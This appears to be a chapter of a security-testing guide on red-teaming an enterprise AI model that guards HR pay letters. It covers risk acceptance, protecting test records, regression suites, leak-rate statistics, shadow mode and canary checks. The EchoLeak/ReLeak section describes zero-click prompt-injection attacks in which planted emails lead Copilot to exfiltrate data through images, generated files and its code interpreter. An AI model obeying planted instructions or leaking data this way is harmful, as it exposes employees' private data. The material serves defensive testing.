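| Accepted by | Head of HR, until 31 January 2027, or until a real letter leaks this way |

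The second row follows the Japan AI Safety Institute's advice to report whether the system's operators noticed a successful attack. The institute also distinguishes emergency, provisional and fundamental measures, which is useful here because turning off link reading protects the letters immediately but stops staff from using the assistant to summarise ordinary links.

Severity is partly a business judgement, so testers should not decide it alone. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's procedure, the red team first writes a report of the facts, and the system's managers check it for errors. Those managers then write a second report on likelihood and business impact. NIST similarly expects assessors to report their findings without bias, and leaves the organisation's leaders to decide afterwards whether to accept the risk. Separating the findings from the decision makes it easier for a tester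 to record a failure plainly the day before a planned release.

The person who accepts a risk should be responsible for the people or data it threatens. If pay letters could leak, the head of HR is a better choice than the product owner, who wants the assistant released and would bear little of the harm. If the risk could seriously harm the whole company, someone more senior should decide.

An accepted risk needs an end date because the reasons for accepting it may not last. The company might accept the open-file route because few staff have the feature, then give the feature to everybody in the spring. When the date arrives, the head of HR has to renew the decision or have the route closed.

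Accepting a risk also leaves the verdict unchanged. If the company changed "failed" to "passed" after the head of HR signed off on the risk, the next reader would think that the block covered open files. The *Annual Self-Assessment Template Completion Guidance*, for a US federal form, has a separate status for a control that an organisation chose not to implement because of its view of the risk, and includes a request for supporting documents. NIST's machine-readable format for assessment results similarly has separate entries for observations, risks and findings.

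### Protecting the records

A full set of records is valuable to an attacker because it holds attacks that worked, the system prompt, the filter's threshold and perhaps text from real documents. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for strict protection of the red-teaming report for this reason. But if the company removes all of this from the records, nobody can check the verdict or repeat the attack.

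Canary records, such as an invented pay letter, let a tester save the evidence in full without exposing a real employee. The saved result never needs to include passwords or access keys, because the name of the test account is enough.

The company can keep two versions of the record. The evidence file contains the full inputs, passages and logs, and only the red team and the owners of the blocks can open it. A shorter version, for managers and most auditors, describes each attack by type and gives the configuration, the counts and the verdict. An auditor who doubts a verdict can ask to inspect the evidence file under supervision.

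Redaction can easily remove too much or too little. If every name becomes a black bar, a reader can't tell whether the name in the answer was already in the question. A consistent label such as "Employee 1" preserves that information. Hashing a salary gives little protection, because anyone could hash every plausible figure and look for a match. Zhou recommends testing whether logs hide sensitive content while keeping enough detail for an investigation. The company can do this with a canary letter by searching the shorter record for the invented name and the 4.37% raise.

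The survey advises organisations to limit how long they keep such logs, and the Japanese guide leaves the period to each organisation's policies. The company might delete the evidence file after a year unless a finding is still open, and keep the shorter record for as long as it uses the assistant. Deleting the evidence earlier would reduce the damage from a breach, but the team needs the saved inputs for retests.

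The company also has to keep both versions out of the assistant's search index. Otherwise, an employee could ask the assistant which attacks had worked. The saved attacks might also work again if the assistant read them while summarizing the test results for a manager.

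## Repeating the tests after every change

Block A is the search rule that hides Restricted documents from staff outside HR. Its test record describes the example company's assistant as it was on the morning of 14 October. By the end of the month, the vendor may have released a new model, a colleague may have reworded the system prompt, and HR may have exported another folder of pay letters. Any of these changes could undo a block that passed its tests. The company therefore keeps a regression suite, a set of tests that it reruns after each change, and decides in advance which tests each kind of change requires.

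### What can undo a block

Zhou lists instability under change as one of six kinds of risk in regulated software that uses language models. The assistant may behave differently after a vendor updates the model, a developer edits a prompt or the retrieval software, or the indexed documents change, even if nobody has touched the application's code. A company that retests only when its own developers release code would miss most of these changes.

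Changes can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In Jannawar's tests, hardening the system prompt cut the success rate of library attacks by about two-thirds, so a colleague who deleted the hardening instructions to save space could nearly triple that rate. A new model can also improve on most tests and get worse on one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did this, with the worse result on malicious instructions in pasted text.

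The full campaign took two testers ten days, so the company can't repeat it every time somebody edits a prompt. Instead, it runs a short set of tests after every change, with one attack, one positive control and one legitimate request for each block. The table lists what the company adds to this set.

| Change | How it can undo a block | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model words salaries in ways the filter misses, or follows planted text more readily | Block C: the full set of trials on the old and new versions. All planted-text attacks. Block B: any new form of tool call |
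| Edited system prompt | Answers change format, or a warning disappears | Block C: the full set of trials. Planted text and ordinary requests |
| New connector or tool | Data gains a new way in or out | Block A: every role on the new route. Block B: every way the tool can send data outside. Attacks that cross from one service to another |
| Newly indexed documents | Unlabelled copies or planted instructions enter the index | A random sample of labels, and a search for each canary |
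| Changed permissions, labels or HR list | The search treats the wrong people as HR staff | Block A: every account, including one that has just left HR |
| Retuned salary filter | The filter misses more salaries or withholds more legitimate answers | Block C: attacks and legitimate requests together |
| New version of the search or mail tool | The new code skips a check on one route | Every route for Block A, or every kind of address for Block B |
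| Supplier update outside the company's control | Any of the above, perhaps without notice | Scheduled checks, then the tests for whatever seems to have changed |

Block A needs little retesting when the model changes, because the search removes the letter before any model receives it. Block B, the mail tool's address check, doesn't depend on the model's judgement either. But a new model might format its tool calls differently, for instance by putting three recipients into one field, so the team collects a few hundred calls from the new model and looks for formats that the old tests didn't cover.

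The risk from a new connector is easy to underestimate because the existing tests can still pass. Suppose the company connects the assistant to its calendar. Block B's tests all pass because the mail tool hasn't changed, but the assistant can now send text out of the company in an invitation to an outside guest. The connector adds a row to the grid of routes and probably a new claim to test.

If several changes arrive in the same week, the team should test them one at a time where possible. Otherwise, when a test fails, the search engineer could end up looking for a fault that the new model caused.

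Zhou also distinguishes changes in what people ask from changes in what counts as a right answer. At the example company, staff might start asking questions in Polish after an acquisition, and the suite would need Polish attacks. The HR manager might also decide that a contractor's day rate now counts as a salary figure, which would make the expected result wrong in some stored tests. The assistant could then pass those tests by doing something the company no longer allows.

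### From a finding to a stored test

The engineer is fixing the leak from pasted links by sending those links through the document search. Before relying on the fix, the team turns the finding into a stored test.

The team begins by reducing the failure to the smallest case that still fails. The tester had pasted the link at the end of a conversation about pay policy. The team removes the earlier messages, and the assistant still summarises the letter. It does the same when the team replaces the buyer's account with a warehouse account. But when the tester gives the letter's title instead of the link, the search removes the letter. The smallest case is therefore a new chat, any account outside HR that can open the file, and a link to a labelled document. This test is quick to run, and reducing the case has also shown that the fault is in how the assistant opens links.

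Reduction is harder for Block C, the salary filter, because the model's answers vary. If an attack stops working after the team removes a sentence, the sentence may have mattered, or the model may have worded its answer differently that time. The team has to run each version several times, or save the answer that got through and give it directly to the filter. The saved answer tests the filter precisely, but the team also keeps the original question because the next model may answer it in words that the saved text doesn't cover.

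The team then restores the old configuration from its snapshot and runs the test on both the old and the fixed configurations. The test should fail on the old one and pass on the fixed one. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the fault. If it fails on both, the fix doesn't work or the test is triggering something else. A company that rents its model should do this promptly, since the vendor may withdraw the old version of the model.

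The next tests are variants, in which the link might point to a folder, come from another app, or sit inside a document that the buyer asks the assistant to read. Some variants should succeed, such as a link to the published pay policy, to catch a fix that stops the leak by making the assistant ignore every link.

Suppose the team writes 20 variants, gives the engineer 12 and keeps 8 hidden. The fix passes all 12 but fails 3 of the hidden ones. The engineer probably wrote a rule that covers only the kinds of link in the 12 visible variants, so other kinds still bypass the search. The tester reports the general type of failure but withholds the exact cases. Once the engineer has seen a hidden case, the tester moves it to the visible set and writes a new one to replace it.

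Hiding tests from a colleague slows the repair, and for Blocks A and B the delay may outweigh the benefit. The engineers for those blocks need a complete list of routes and input types to check that the code handles each one, so the team should hide only particular examples. Hidden tests are most useful for Block C, because a classifier retrained on the visible attacks may learn those phrasings and little else.

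### EchoLeak and ReLeak

A fix can pass every stored test and still leave the wider weakness open. In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security found an attack, which it called EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data by emailing an employee. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim told Microsoft at the time and published the details in June, once Microsoft had addressed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

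The attack got past four safeguards, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports:

- classifiers that look for injected instructions;
- a filter that removes outside links from answers;
- a browser rule that limits where the page may load content from;
- citations, which would have shown the employee that Copilot had used the email.

No administrator could have prevented the attack by changing a setting. Microsoft fixed the service and confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

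Ravia argued that defenders should address the whole class of attacks in which untrusted text directs a model towards trusted data. Ravia compared this class to the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Once programmers had identified stack overflows as a distinct problem, they could build a defence that stops most such attacks in any program. Aim sold guardrails for AI applications, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its product.

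Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the same research team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which disclosed three more ways to steal data from Copilot without a click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each attack again starts with an email, which Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary work question. The attacks differ in how they send the data out.

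| Exit | Component involved | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | Bing's servers, which fetched the image from outside | 15 November |
| A document that Copilot created | Background processing of stored files | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code interpreter's network isolation | 17 September |

Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers and told customers they did not need to act. When Cato published, it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Cato had sent its reports between 29 July and 20 August, so the image exit stayed open for between 87 and 109 days after Microsoft learned of it.

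Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". That is fair for this class of attack but may not be for EchoLeak itself. Neither press account of ReLeak describes the original EchoLeak attack working again, so Microsoft may have repaired it properly. The new attacks got data out by other routes, some of which Copilot had gained along with new features.

One exit did have a precedent in SearchLeak, an attack that Varonis Threat Labs disclosed in June 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how SearchLeak also sent data out through Bing, but needed the victim to click a link. A stored test based on SearchLeak, including variants that needed no click, might have exposed the later flaw. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft ran such tests.

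The code interpreter deserves particular attention because its isolation is a fixed rule outside the model, the kind of block that security specialists usually prefer. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the interpreter. Cato's team got data out anyway, so the guarantee needed testing like any other claim. Customers can also use the interpreter in agents they build with Microsoft's tools. Cato has not confirmed that the flaw affected those agents, so a company that has built one should include the interpreter in its own isolation tests.

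For the example company, closing an instance means that one planted email no longer works. Closing the class would require a broader guarantee, such as that no company data can leave by any route after the assistant has read anything from outside. The team can test much of that guarantee without inventing an attack. It lists every route out, including images, links, created files and running code, and tries to send a canary value through each one directly. The list gets longer whenever the assistant gains a feature.

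The testers also have to keep watching the outside server after the chat closes, and the company does so for an hour. According to Antipov, the created documents in Cato's trials leaked data one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened them. A tester who stopped watching when the chat closed would have missed the leak and recorded a pass.

Enforcing the broad claim strictly would also block some legitimate work. If the company can't accept that, it has to block each exit individually and risk missing one.

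### Why a suite that always passes loses value

A few months in, every stored test passes after every change. This is weaker evidence that the blocks hold than it was at first, because engineers can see the tests and have adjusted the blocks until they pass. Attackers have also changed their methods. Cato's team used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts, so phrasings from the spring may be a poor sample of what an attacker would try in December.

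Some tests may also pass only because they have stopped working. To find out, the team can break the blocks on purpose in the test environment. It might turn off the label rule for one mail folder, add an outside domain to the list of company domains, or raise the salary filter's threshold. If the suite detects eight of ten such faults, the team needs tests for the other two. This exercise measures how well the suite detects faults, which another clean run does not. The team chooses faults that have occurred in real systems, such as Copilot's failure to apply a label rule in two mail folders, because it is easy to invent faults that the suite is sure to catch.

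New attacks come from the company's own incidents, published cases like ReLeak and a few days of fresh red teaming each quarter. For Block C, the company keeps 200 of its 300 attacks fixed and replaces the other 100 every quarter. If it replaced all 300, nobody could tell whether a higher success rate came from a weaker block or from better attacks. The team runs each new batch against the current version before using it to test the next version.

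Old tests for Blocks A and B can stay in the suite indefinitely because they take seconds to run. A test that has passed for two years is still the quickest way to notice that an old fault has returned. The team deletes a test only when the route it checks no longer exists.

### Comparing Block C before and after a new model

The company wants to move to a new model version. Attempts to get a salary figure past the filter succeeded 2 times in 300 (0.7%) with the old version and 9 times in 300 (3%) with the new one. The new rate is more than four times as high, but the counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

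Fisher's exact test measures how surprising the difference would be if the change of model had made none. In that case, the 11 successes would be scattered at random over the 600 attempts, and each would be about as likely to fall in the old run as in the new one. It is much like tossing a coin 11 times and getting two heads. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 2 and 9, in either direction, is

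p = 0.063

The conventional threshold is 0.05. A company that blocked a release only when the new version was "significantly worse" would release this one.

That would be a mistake, partly because the sample is too small to detect the rise reliably. If the true success rates are 2 in 300 and 9 in 300, a comparison of this size would reach the threshold only about 46% of the time. To detect the rise 80% of the time, the team would need about 600 attempts on each version.

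The conclusion also depends on which test the team picks. If the team looks only for an increase in leaks, because nobody would hold back a release for leaking less, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03. A chi-squared test without a correction for small counts also gives 0.03. Either choice is defensible only if the team makes it before seeing the results.

A better design runs the same 300 attacks on both versions and compares the results attack by attack. Only the attacks with different outcomes matter. If the two attacks that beat the old version are among the nine that beat the new one, then seven succeeded only on the new version and none only on the old. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of all seven going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁷, or about 0.016. If the two sets of successes don't overlap, the split is nine to two, and the chance of a split at least that uneven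 is about 0.07. The same totals can be fairly strong or rather weak evidence, and the company can tell which only if it has recorded the result of each attack separately.

All these calculations treat the attacks as independent, so the evidence is weaker if many attempts repeat the same attack. The same judge must also score both runs. If the judge is a rented model that may have changed, the team has it rescore the saved answers from the old run.

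Failing to find a difference between two versions doesn't show that there is none. If successful attacks rise from 2 to 9, a 95% interval for the increase in the success rate reaches about 5 percentage points, and the company would be unlikely to accept a filter that leaked that much more. Before release, it should ask whether the tests have shown that the new version is good enough.

The company had already set a limit of 0.5% for successful attacks on Block C. If the new version's true rate were 0.5%, the chance of nine or more successes in 300 would be about 1 in 40,000. The new version clearly exceeds the limit, so the company should not release it with the present filter. Testing against the limit requires no comparison with the old version, and the result is far clearer than the p-value.

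The old version's 2 successes in 300 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.1%, so the version that staff use today hasn't met the limit either. The company needs to run more trials of that version, or a named person has to accept the risk in the meantime.

A fixed limit also protects against slow decline. If each release raised the success rate by half, four releases would take it from 0.7% to 3.4%, and a test against the previous version would probably miss each increase. Comparing with the previous version is still useful because it helps find the cause of a rise.

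A written rule for Block C might therefore be:

- Hold the release if the results are incompatible with the limit.
- If they are compatible with the limit but do not establish it, run a second batch whose size the team fixed in advance, and decide on all the results together.
- Whatever the count, have a person read every success before the release.

A team that keeps adding batches until the result looks acceptable will eventually get a pass by chance. A suite with 20 independent comparisons, each using a threshold of 0.05, will also produce at least one false alarm in about 64% of releases. The team should therefore run a fresh batch when it sees a single low p-value among many.

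Reading the nine leaks may settle the matter faster than statistics. If seven of them are monthly payments, the new model probably tends to give salaries by the month. The engineer can retune the filter to catch monthly figures. The team then repeats both the trials and the legitimate requests, because the retuned filter may also start withholding the supplier's monthly invoices.

### Real requests with actions disabled

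Test questions differ from what 5,000 people ask on an ordinary workday, so before releasing a new version, the company can run it for two weeks on copies of real requests while staff see only the current version's answers. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The new version searches with the permissions of the user who made the request, but when it calls the mail tool, the tool records the call and sends nothing.

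At a million answers a year, the company's assistant gives about 4,000 each working day. Copying one request in ten to the new version for ten working days gives 4,000 pairs of answers. If the current filter withholds 0.3% of legitimate answers, the team would expect it to withhold about 12 in the sample. If the new version withholds 40, someone can read them all in a morning and find out why.

The team compares the two versions' written answers, the passages the search returned, the tools the model called and the recipients it specified. Two versions can give the buyer the same delivery dates even if one also tried to copy the email to an outside address. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, likewise want evaluations of agents to cover process signals, such as broken constraints and the completeness of the trace, as well as outcomes.

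The trial version has to run without outside connections. Disabling the mail tool isn't enough, since none of the three ReLeak exits involved sending a message. The team stores the trial version's answers as plain text so that no browser loads an image from them. The team also has to stop the trial version from saving files where other software might process them.

The trial gets less realistic as a task goes on. If the recording tool reports that a message was sent, the model carries on as though it had been, but no reply ever comes. If the tool reports an error, the model may try something it would never do in production. The results are reliable for single questions but not for long tasks with many actions.

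Few of the copied requests will be attacks, so the trial gives good evidence about false alarms and accidental leaks but poor evidence about whether the block would resist an attacker. It also creates a second copy of whatever staff typed, including health problems and complaints about managers. The company should tell staff about the trial, restrict who can read the results and delete them soon afterwards.

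### Scheduled canary checks

These tests won't catch a change the supplier makes between the company's releases. Customers received Microsoft's ReLeak fixes without having to do anything, and a harmful change could arrive the same way. The company therefore runs a small set of checks on the live system at fixed times.

| Check | How often | Sound an alarm if |
|---|---|---|
| Block A: the buyer's test account asks for the canary letter on every route, including each mail folder | Daily | Any part of the letter appears in the retrieved passages or the answer |
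| Block B: a test account asks the assistant to email the outside mailbox, and a script sends the same call to the mail tool | Daily | A message arrives |
| Block C: 50 varied requests for invented salaries | Weekly | Two or more figures get through |
| The HR account asks for the letter, and a test account emails a colleague | Daily, with the checks above | Either request fails |

The last row contains the benign controls. For Blocks A and B, a daily check should detect a complete failure on a tested route within a day. A company with a labelled canary in Sent Items could have noticed Copilot's label failure well before Microsoft's alert.

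Block C needs a different alarm because it leaks occasionally even when nothing has changed. At the old rate of 2 in 300, 50 weekly attempts produce at least one leak in about 28% of weeks, so staff would soon ignore an alarm triggered by a single leak. An alarm that requires two leaks would go off by chance in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. At the new rate of 9 in 300, it would go off in about 44% of weeks, giving the company about a 90% chance of noticing the change within four weeks. That is a long time for salaries to be leaking. More attempts each week would shorten it but would require more model usage.

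An alarm doesn't identify what changed, so the team first confirms that the check is working, then compares the day's settings with the last snapshot. If the company's settings are the same, a supplier probably changed something. The team asks the supplier and, until it learns more, treats the assistant as a new version and runs the tests for a new model. For Block A or B, the person authorised to suspend the assistant should switch off the affected route before investigating, because a letter that reaches the buyer's test account could also reach the real buyer.
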